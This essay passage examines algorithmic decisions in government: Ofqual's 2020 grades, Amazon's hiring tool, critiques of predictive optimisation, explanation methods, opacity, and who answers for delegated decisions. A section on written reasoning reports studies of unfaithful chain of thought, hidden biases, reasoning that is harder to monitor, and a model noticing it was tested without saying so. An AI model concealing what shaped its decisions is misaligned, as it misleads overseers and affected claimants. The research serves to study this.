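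Of the 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1 per cent were lower than the teachers' grades, 2.2 per cent were higher and the rest were the same. About 25,000 fell by two grades or more. The formula largely met the minister's target. The share of A and A* grades rose by 2.4 percentage points on 2019, whereas teachers' grades would have raised it by 12.5. Ofqual had also tested the method on 2019 results. Leaving out the smallest entries, it put more than 90 per cent of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. But the test assumed that teachers would rank pupils correctly, and a pupil can lose a university place over one grade.

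The specification made no allowance for a brilliant pupil at a school that had never produced a top grade. If her class had an academic record similar to those of earlier classes, the school would get no top grades. Williamson had also asked for appeals to focus on whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly, so the pupil could not appeal on the ground that the rule gave her the wrong grade. She would have had to sit an exam in the autumn instead.

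On results day, 13 August, Williamson wrote to Ofqual again, recalling his "over-riding priority" that pupils should receive grades reflecting the work they had put in. His March direction had conflicted with that priority, because a cap based on a school's history takes little account of one pupil's work. Within days, final grades replaced the calculated ones. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers these final grades, for which each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were therefore A or A*.

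In March the government had treated generous grades as a serious harm, but under the new rule in August it treated them as far less harmful than grades that were too low. For the following year, *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021) told the regulator to use teachers' assessments from the start. The letters clearly show that the government set the formula's target, though who should answer for the formula is a separate question.

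### Amazon's hiring tool

Unlike Ofqual's staff, who wrote their formula down, Amazon's engineers had software learn one from examples, so nobody had to state what the company was looking for. Dastin (2018) describes the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with it. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men.

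Amazon's hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, explains that a tool that picks résumés resembling its training examples is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Resemblance to past hires had become the target, though no manager would have openly stated it as a hiring criterion.

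Amazon edited the software to ignore the offending terms, but that left the target unchanged, and other words could have had the same effect in the models. Dastin's sources said the tool also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, and that Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. They said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but hadn't relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

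If Amazon had instead tried to predict how well applicants would perform in the job, it would have had no performance data on those it had rejected. That target also faces a broader objection.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues coined the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Their definition excludes software that copies past decisions, as Amazon's tool seems to have done, and hand-written formulas like Ofqual's. They object that such systems replace a debate about several goals with a search for accuracy on one, and list seven flaws:

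- A good prediction may not show what would help. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't change that.
- The target differs from what the decision-maker cares about.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict. A simple model with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
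- Differences in error rates between groups can survive any technical fix.
- Proper appeals use up the savings that justified automation.
- People adapt to the score. A proposed American system for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, and so given those with failing kidneys less reason to look after them.

Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight of the systems they studied. They conclude that developers and decision-makers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws, so that critics don't have to prove harm each time. They called such systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their February 2023 draft, and wrote in the abstract of the 2024 published version that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms".

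Much of the evidence is incomplete. For some of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, Wang and colleagues relied on their own analysis or on research into similar systems. They didn't score judges, caseworkers or points tables against the same seven flaws, though several would apply. A judge who sets bail, for example, also has to predict behaviour that is hard to predict, and may give no usable reasons.

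Recht quotes critics of pre-trial risk scores and replies that Burgess devised his points table to support a more liberal parole system. He also points to the long record, including Meehl's review, of formulas matching or beating experts. But he thinks the contest is rigged, because once everyone agrees to judge decisions by their average success, a rule built to maximise it will win almost by definition. His defence therefore concedes much to the critics, since judging by averages is also a choice that somebody makes in the specification.

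Defenders can also argue that some decisions need only a prediction. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a choice that has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no policy problem like this. High bail, for instance, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend.

The two camps have since moved closer. Recht and all four critics co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which proposes treating a predictive tool as a change of policy and comparing its results with those of the rules or discretion it would replace. The paper describes a mixed record for such tools. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising students with the help of data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but Wisconsin's system for spotting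 likely school dropouts seems to have had little or no effect.

Sometimes an agency would do better to spend its money on something other than prediction. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares better predictions with the capacity to screen more people, and finds that screening capacity sometimes matters more. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model in which aid aimed at individuals does better than aid to whole groups only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard when places are scarce and many people deserve them.

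The burden of proof they set seems right where the state imposes something on people who can't go elsewhere, such as detention or a fraud investigation. They ask for less when the stakes are low or people have a choice. But the existing practice should have to meet the same burden, or the presumption will protect harsh judges as well as defendants. The definition also looks too narrow. Ofqual's formula used no machine learning, yet its target was a poor match for what pupils cared about, and they had little chance to contest the result.

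### Instructions in words

A decision-maker who uses a language model can replace the formula with an instruction such as "Refer claims with suspicious earnings to an investigator, but make allowances for vulnerable people." In this specification, "suspicious" stands in for the threshold, "vulnerable" defines the exception, and "make allowances" is the only guidance on weights. The model fills in the rest each time it reads a file, and how it does so depends partly on how its supplier trained it.

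A language model can improve on a points table because it can use facts that nobody created a column for. If a note in the file says that the claimant spent March in hospital, the model can connect the stay to the missing payslips. Many unusual cases, known as "broken legs", therefore no longer need their own exception.

The drawback of leaving gaps in written principles is that different models fill them differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues examined the principles that AI companies write to shape their models' behaviour. They generated scenarios in which a model could not satisfy two legitimate principles at once, and gave them to twelve leading models from four companies. The models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Where the models disagreed strongly, the written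 principles were likely to contradict each other or be ambiguous.

The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the count doesn't show how often an ordinary instruction would go wrong. Companies also use such principles in training, whereas an agency writes its instruction after training. But "catch fraud" and "make allowances" conflict in much the same way, so changing suppliers could also change the agency's policy on vulnerable claimants.

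Because disagreement is linked to bad drafting, the agency can test its instruction with little effort. It can give the instruction and 200 old files to two different models and a few caseworkers, then read the files on which they disagree. Each disagreement probably marks a question the instruction left open, which the director can answer in the next draft. After several rounds the instruction will be longer and more rigid, and the agency will have lost some of the flexibility it wanted from a language model. The agency can reasonably stop when the director would be content to leave the remaining disagreements to a caseworker.

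The director can also work out how the model weighs a missed fraud against the investigation of an honest claimant, by checking the claims it refers on about half of repeated runs. These claims are close to the model's threshold. If one in five of them turns out to be fraudulent, the threshold is about 0.2, which means the model is treating a missed fraud as four times as bad as investigating an honest claimant. A director who believes that investigating an honest claimant is the worse error would need to rewrite the instruction.

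## What must be understood about the algorithm, and by whom

How much someone needs to understand about an algorithm depends on what they have to do about it. A director who works out a language model's threshold from its borderline referrals has learned something important without understanding how the model works. But knowing the threshold would not help a claimant whose payments have just stopped.

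The decision-maker needs to know whether the algorithm is doing what they authorised across thousands of cases, and can learn much of this from error rates and test files. An official reviewing a single output needs to know whether that output is wrong. The decision subject needs to know why the decision went against her and what she could say or do to change it.

An explanation can meet one of these needs and fail another. Suppose an agency has three grounds for refusing a woman help with her rent: she sent no tenancy agreement, her savings are over the limit and her partner earns too much. Its letter mentions only the tenancy agreement. A reviewing official can see that the agreement is missing and correctly uphold the refusal. But when the woman gets a copy from her landlord and applies again, the agency refuses her six weeks later because of her savings. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026),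 a study of how language models explain refusals, warns of this problem and recommends that explanations of eligibility decisions name every reason, or at least say that more than one applies. The director would learn very little even from a complete letter, because one correct refusal doesn't show how the algorithm treats other applicants.

### Models that people can read

One option is an algorithm simple enough to read in full. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of such models, gives an example that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest.

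A 30-year-old defendant can check this prediction by hand. If the court's records show four earlier offences and he has committed only two, he can see that the record is wrong and that correcting it would change the prediction. The reviewing official can do the same check, and the decision-maker can read the whole rule before adopting it.

Anyone who reads the rule can also see that it treats 19-year-old men differently from 19-year-old women, which some people will find unacceptable. A readable rule makes such problems visible but does not solve them. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes an imaginary formula for allocating donated organs that is simple and otherwise fair, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood the formula would trust it less because of that penalty.

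Simple models can do very well on tables of facts such as criminal records. Babic and colleagues note that for text and images, there may sometimes be no simple model that performs as well as a black box.

### Explanations produced after the fact

An agency that uses a black box can explain the black box's outputs with a second program, and LIME is one of the best-known methods. Babic and colleagues use the example of Steve, whose loan application a lender has refused. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, with more income in one and less debt in another, and runs the black box on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The lender can turn the weights into a sentence, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been 10 per cent higher."

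The weighted sum approximates a curve with a straight line, so it fits well near Steve and may fit badly further away. Suppose Steve earns £20,000 and each extra £1,000 raises his chance of approval by 3 percentage points, but only up to £24,000. Extending the line would suggest that another £10,000 would add 30 points, when it would add only 12. Stacey, who has a different income, might get quite different weights from the same black box.

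SHAP, another popular method, divides the credit for an output among the facts that went into it. Babic and colleagues explain the idea with a shared taxi that costs $20. If Alice books it, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books it, his ride costs $15, because his passenger rating is worse, and adding Alice costs $5. Alice's share is the average of 10 and 5, or $7.50, and Bob's is the average of 10 and 15, or $12.50. SHAP estimates a similar average for each fact about a claimant. It might show that a fraud score is 45 points above average and that 30 of those points come from one employer's payroll record.

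Babic and colleagues regard both methods as rationalisations because neither exposes the model's inner workings. That is a good reason not to give claimants advice based on them, but the criticism seems too harsh when officials are the ones using them. If the claimant never worked for the employer in the payroll record, the official can find this serious error in a minute, and it hardly matters whether the record contributed 30 points or 25 to the score. The danger is that an official who sees nothing odd in the breakdown will conclude that the score is right.

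### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems reasonable to a reader and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Caseworkers can read a chain of thought without any training, so they may accept it as the explanation even when it is plausible but not faithful. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary patterns look like principled reasoning.

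A common test of faithfulness is to slip a hint into a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

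Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He suggests that the models systematically suppress the information. Brevity may explain part of the gap, since final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning. In either case, an agency that copies only the final answer into its letters may leave out information that affected the decision. The figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and they come from exam questions rather than benefit claims.

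In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are closer to the decisions an agency faces. Their software produced pairs of applications that differed in one detail. It looked for details that shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the pairs where it made a difference. In one pair with identical debt-to-income ratios, the model's reasoning treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

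The effects were mostly small, and the hidden gender and ethnic biases the study found all favoured women and minorities. The pair of loan applications is still worrying for anyone who relies on officials to catch errors, because an official who read only the refusal would see a sensible reason, too much debt, and uphold it. The director would learn more from running a few thousand paired files than from reading as many explanations.

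Problems can also arise when a language model only writes the letter explaining a decision. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined models that turn a breakdown of an adverse decision into prose. The two smallest models correctly stated whether a fact had counted for or against the person only 71 to 76 per cent of the time. Across all the models, 86 per cent of such mistakes presented a favourable fact as a reason for the refusal. A claimant who believed the letter might spend months trying to change something that had helped her. The two most expensive models were much more faithful to the breakdown, so paying more for a model may be worthwhile here.

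Written reasoning is still useful evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour, although some omit a feature that demonstrably affects the decision. Research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If so, an agency can probably trust a written calculation of someone's entitlement more than a paragraph on whether she seems honest.

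Newer models may need to write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but has now moved towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

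Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into text that anyone can read, whereas earlier tools gave results that only trained researchers could interpret. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Most benefit agencies couldn't use them on a rented model, because only the supplier can see its internal activity.

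### Whether consequential decisions require readable models

Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation produced after the fact must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, the agency could use the explanation instead. She also argued that agencies often lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model. The two-fact model that did about as well as COMPAS supports this claim.

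Babic and colleagues reply that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and justifiable. On the account they favour, a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. Doctors recommend paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials and regulators have given them good reason to trust it. Similarly, an appeal judge checks only whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without investigating what really motivated the decision.

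This reply works well for many benefits refusals. Suppose a letter says that the claimant had savings of £17,400 on 3 March and that the legal limit is £16,000. She can dispute the figure with a bank statement. If the figure is right, so is the refusal, whether the agency used a points table or a neural network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) takes this approach to CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. It translates the eligibility rules into formal logic so that software can check whether an explanation complies with the law. The paper argues that a government explanation should give the legal basis for a decision, not just statistical associations.

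The reply is much weaker if the agency stops payments because of a fraud score. No statute lists which earnings patterns count as suspicious, so the prediction itself is the reason. Telling the claimant that the score is usually right and the scheme is fair overall gives her nothing to dispute. The comparison with appeals also fails. An appeal judge can leave the facts alone because both sides have already had a chance to argue about them at trial, but this claimant has had no trial.

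In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira defends reliance on opaque guidance more broadly. He distinguishes knowing conformity, in which people understand what justifies the guidance they follow, from mere conformity, in which they know only what to do. A child who stays away from the stove because her parents told her to avoids a burn just as well as one who understands heat. Adults depend on doctors in much the same way. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour and argues that it lets people achieve more than if each worked everything out alone.

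Ferreira's argument fairly defends a caseworker who sends a claim scoring 85 to an investigator without knowing why it got that score. It doesn't help an official whose job is to catch the score's mistakes, because she needs some grounds for disagreeing with it. Ferreira also assumes that the process works and holds that people have to judge it by its outcomes, but the first agency sees outcomes only for the claims it investigates. And a claimant, unlike the child, isn't following guidance. The agency uses the score to protect its budget, whereas the child's parents are trying to protect her.

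It therefore seems right to require readable models for some consequential decisions, but not all. When the law gives reasons that a claimant can check, an opaque model can be acceptable, provided the director tests it for hidden influences such as the one in the loan example. When the prediction is the only reason, the agency should use a readable model or let the score trigger nothing worse than a closer look at the file. In either case, a readable model is the better choice if it is nearly as accurate, because everyone can check it more easily.

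### Why a decision-maker may prefer secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, doubt the assumption, made throughout the dispute so far, that agencies would explain their algorithms if they could. The decision-maker was the principal in the economists' models of delegation, but Cofone and Strandburg treat it as an agent of the public, with its own interests and better information than the people it serves. An agency director whose fraud score is barely better than chance, or who lowered the threshold to meet a savings target, has good reason to like a system that outsiders can't inspect.

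Decision-makers often defend secrecy by saying that people would otherwise game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

- The algorithm relies on imperfect stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about.
- The disclosure concerns facts that people can change.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves a person's result without making them any more deserving of it.

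A claimant can't change her age or the target and training data the agency chose. The first agency could publish much about its score and withhold only a few details, such as the fact that round-number earnings raise the score.

The other common defence is trade secrecy, which is meant to help companies recover what they spend on innovation. That justification makes little sense when a public body has paid a supplier to build a custom system, since the contract already covers the cost. It is more plausible for a product that the supplier sells to many customers.

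Cofone and Strandburg would start with error rates, which an agency can publish without helping cheats or competitors. If the errors differ sharply between groups, or are mostly of one kind, the agency should have to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. It need not disclose the same things to everyone, so an auditor might see details that claimants don't. A lopsided pattern can be innocent. An agency that sets a threshold of 80 accepts many missed frauds in order to spare honest claimants, and the director should be able to explain that easily. Unmeasured error rates are a harder problem. An agency can't publish them, and one with something to hide has little reason to measure them, so the duty to disclose would have to include a duty to collect the data.

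### Secrecy in court: Loomis and SyRI

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, along with a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be. The judge referred to them anyway. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

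In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis had seen the report and could check its accuracy against his own answers and his public criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required future reports to warn, among other things, that the company kept the tool's weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies had questioned its treatment of minority offenders.

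Loomis could therefore correct a wrong fact but couldn't find out how much any fact affected his score. If he had found an error in his age at first arrest, he couldn't have shown that it moved him from medium to high risk. The warnings are also of limited use to a judge, who learns to be careful with the score but not how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how it worked and received few answers.

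The District Court of The Hague took a different view of secrecy in February 2020, when civil society groups challenged SyRI, the Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. The law behind SyRI let public bodies combine 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debt and benefits records, to identify people worth investigating. The state did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them, and it refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators because people might adjust their behaviour.

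The state told the court that SyRI was a fairly simple system that did not use deep learning. The court said it couldn't verify this because the state had not shown it the model. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify such an intrusion into private life. The government did not appeal.

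The two rulings are not directly comparable, because the American court reviewed one man's sentence and the Dutch court reviewed a whole law. Still, secrecy counted against Loomis in Wisconsin, where he lacked the information to make his case, but against the state in The Hague. The Dutch approach gives better incentives, because a government that loses whenever it can't show how its system works has a reason to buy systems whose workings it can show. The judgment did not require the state to publish everything, so the state could still show a model to inspectors without showing it to claimants.

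### Trust through institutions

Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, argue that such inspectors matter more than explanations do. They borrow a distinction between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that defeats even experts. Disclosure can fix secrecy, and hiring an expert can help with a lack of knowledge, but neither does much about complexity. For example, following the 175 billion calculations behind a single word from ChatGPT would mean repeating them.

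Dowding and Taylor point out that perfect monitoring defeats the purpose of delegating. A car owner who watches the mechanic's every move might as well fix the car herself. In practice she relies on the mechanic's reputation, and airline passengers rely on safety standards and inspections. Dowding and Taylor conclude that people need to be able to evaluate an algorithm, which doesn't always require understanding it. They want auditors, certifiers and regulators to supply the evaluations, and they want enough competition for people to be able to choose between algorithms.

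Their argument covers only people who have some say in whether to use an algorithm, and they deliberately set aside harms to everyone else. A claimant can't take her claim to a rival agency with a better fraud score, so competition will not protect her. Inspection could protect her, just as aviation rules protect people who live under flight paths as well as passengers. But the inspector would have to be independent of the agency and able to run test files through the system, which nobody could do in Loomis's case.

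An inspector can establish that 4 per cent of an agency's refusals are wrong and order the agency to improve, but can't tell a particular claimant whether her refusal was one of them. To find out, she still needs a letter that lists all the reasons and the facts behind them, and an official who will read her reply.

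## Who answers for a delegated decision

The official who reads the claimant's reply can correct a wrong refusal, but she probably didn't choose the algorithm, its target or its threshold. If the claimant asks why the agency lets a score affect decisions like hers at all, somebody else has to answer. Frimpong's principle of moral authorship requires somebody to own the decision, but owning it doesn't always mean deserving blame for it. A director whose sensible choice turned out badly may have done nothing wrong, yet still owe the claimant an explanation and a correction. (Who has to pay compensation is a matter for the law.)

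### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to answer for the harm they do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know enough to predict how it will behave.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its makers and users can't fully predict or control it.
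3. The machine can't be responsible, because it isn't a moral agent.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

One of Matthias's examples is a toy that learns its way around a new home and injures a child. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody would answer for some of their actions.

The second premise is false of many government algorithms. Ofqual's grading formula didn't rewrite itself, and a statistical score keeps the same weights until somebody changes them. A weaker version is more widely true, since nobody chose the individual weights in a language model and nobody can test the model on every possible file.

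Whether that is enough for a gap depends on how much knowledge the first premise requires. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.8, 10 of the 100 people investigated were honest. A director who approves that threshold doesn't know which honest people will be investigated, but knows enough to answer for investigating them. Matthias's argument is therefore most plausible for harms that nobody expected even in general terms.

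### Tracing responsibility to whoever delegated

In the doctoral philosophy thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) denies that people need control and knowledge at the moment of a harm to be responsible for it. Porter argues that if they decided to delegate a task, the consequences are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally. The argument rests on three features of delegation: the person delegating deliberately sets the task in motion, the system takes a human's place in carrying it out, and the system is authorised to do so.

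Setting something in motion doesn't by itself make someone responsible for what follows. Somebody who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. An agency's fraud score differs from the ball because it selects people for investigation in the agency's name.

More than one person can be a delegator in Porter's sense. When a self-driving car hits a child, Porter holds the owner, the regulators who approved the car and the engineers who judged it ready each answerable for their part. A scientist whose discovery the engineers used is, in her view, too remote to be answerable. For a fraud score, the equivalents would be the director, any ministry that approved the scheme, and the people at the supplier who decided the score was ready to sell.

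Suppose a supermarket chain installs new payroll software after the director signs the resolution. The software records holiday pay as income from a second job, and the score sends 300 honest shop workers to investigators. Porter's principle covers this harm even if nobody could have foreseen it, so the delegators have to justify what they did. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question. She thinks they escape blame only if they took reasonable care, considered matters such as whether the risks were fairly shared, and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing those risks on others.

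Porter is convincing on the duty to answer. If a cook serves a guest a dish that sets off an allergy nobody knew about, she isn't guilty, but she can't shrug and carry on eating. The shop workers are owed a similar response. They need somebody to explain what happened, clear their names and fix the score, and the director can do all this without having been at fault.

Porter's standard for blame seems too strict. Under it, the owner of a self-driving car could be blameworthy for an unforeseeable accident because she was only going to the supermarket, and most ordinary driving would be blameworthy for the same reason. Porter replies in part that delegating to a machine imposes a different kind of risk, but that is a weak reason for blame if the machine drives more safely than its owner. The standard is more reasonable for a public agency, because claimants can't refuse the risks it imposes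 on them.

Tracing is also hard to apply to the second agency, where nobody decided to delegate. Porter's principle traces responsibility to someone who meant to hand over a decision, and this agency has no such person. Its director must still answer for the decisions, because running an office includes knowing who or what makes them. Without that duty, an agency could avoid responsibility by letting its software take over gradually and never writing anything down.

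### Agency laundering

Sometimes a person who is responsible for a decision obscures that responsibility by delegating it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with criminals who mix illegal cash into the takings of a legitimate business. Their first example involves no technology. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but would rather avoid the anger of those who teach it. The head appoints a committee whose members are certain to vote for abolition, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

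On their definition, people launder their agency when all of the following are true:

- They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
- They give a process, a person or a machine a part in causing what happens there.
- They present it as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
- This obscures how much they caused themselves.
- As a result, they fail to give an adequate account of what happened.

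The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A head who appoints a committee out of a commitment to democracy, while knowing how it will probably vote, has to explain only the decision to appoint it. In the original example, the committee is a sham, and the teachers can't question the real reasons because they don't know those reasons exist.

Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Houston's school district, which used a system called EVAAS in deciding which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS uses pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to their progress. Teachers couldn't realistically have their scores checked, because recalculating one score meant recalculating them all. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils can progress for reasons that have little to do with their teacher. The American Statistical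 Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on the test scores that such systems use.

The district told the dismissed teachers that they were ineffective. Rubel and colleagues argue that this was probably often untrue, and that praising EVAAS for one thing it did well obscured the district's decision to dismiss people for results they didn't control. The teachers therefore couldn't get a proper account of why they lost their jobs.

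In the university example, the head of department knew the committee was a sham, but Houston's officials may have sincerely believed that EVAAS measured good teaching. If so, they gave their real reason, though it was a bad one. Rubel and colleagues leave open how far laundering has to be intentional. A dismissed teacher may not care about the distinction, but it affects the remedy. Officials who are mistaken need better evidence, but if they are using the algorithm to avoid responsibility, somebody needs the power to make them answer for the decision.

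Rubel and colleagues don't think the Loomis case involved laundering, because Wisconsin's Supreme Court requires judges to support any use of a COMPAS score with independent factors. They acknowledge that the trial judge could have supplied his own reasons after the score had swayed him. In that case the requirement would add written reasons without changing what determined the sentence.

People can also use the idea of a responsibility gap to avoid blame for their own decisions. Suppose a company sells Matthias's toy without testing whether it can knock over a toddler, then says nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn. The company still chose the toy's size, weight and speed, and chose to skip the test.

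### Moral crumple zones

When the people who chose a system avoid blame, it may fall on somebody with much less power. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and those who built it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle a confusing situation by hand.

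The second agency's caseworkers are in a similar position. A caseworker with sixty files to clear in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If she approves a disastrous refusal, the record will show her name and the time she clicked, but probably not who set the workload.

In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) argues that this kind of blame falls on whoever is closest to the final act and easiest to replace. In his main example, a recruiter reviews applicants whom an AI has ranked by their chance of becoming a "high performer". She has more control than Elish's pilots because she can override any recommendation, but she had no part in defining high performance. If the firm dismisses her over a discriminatory shortlist, it will appear to have held somebody accountable, but her successor will get a list based on the same definition.

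Walton offers no data on how often this happens, but experiments suggest that observers can blame people more than machines. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for imagined accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

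A caseworker who approves a wrong score is in much the same position as a driver who fails to correct a machine's mistake. But people might judge a benefit decision differently from a fatal crash, especially if they already dislike the agency.

In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. So an official who hopes that an algorithm will take some of the blame may be right. When a director delegates a decision this way, the caseworker who checks the algorithm's output may get more than her share of the blame. Researchers could test this by giving participants a story about a director, a caseworker and an algorithm, and asking how much blame or punishment each deserves.

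### Objections to an accurate algorithm

Some people would object to using an algorithm for certain decisions even if it decided exactly as a good official would have and a named director answered for it.

One objection to delegating criminal sentencing draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1965 argument that punishment expresses condemnation as well as imposing hardship. When a judge gives a longer sentence for a racist attack, she tells the victim and everyone else how seriously the community takes the crime. A judge who passes on whatever sentence the software recommends hasn't weighed the crime, so she isn't condemning it, even if the number of years is right. The company that wrote the software can't condemn the offender on her behalf, because nobody gave it the standing to speak for the community.

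This objection leaves room for some algorithms. A public sentencing commission could write a formula that adds two years for a racist motive, and the commission would then be condemning the offender. It couldn't condemn as easily through a model whose weights nobody chose or a product whose maker keeps the method secret. The objection also has little force outside criminal law. An agency that refuses someone help with rent because her savings are too high isn't condemning her, although it would be if it found her guilty of fraud.

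A broader objection is that people facing grave decisions deserve to have another person take their situation seriously. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that somebody has to feel the significance of sending a defendant to prison or denying a patient treatment, and take responsibility for doing it to that particular person. She bases this on recognition respect, which people are owed simply as human beings. This respect matters most where the decision-maker already has duties to the person, as judges and doctors do. An AI can reach the right answer, but it can't share the defendant's vulnerability or recognise her as an equal. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

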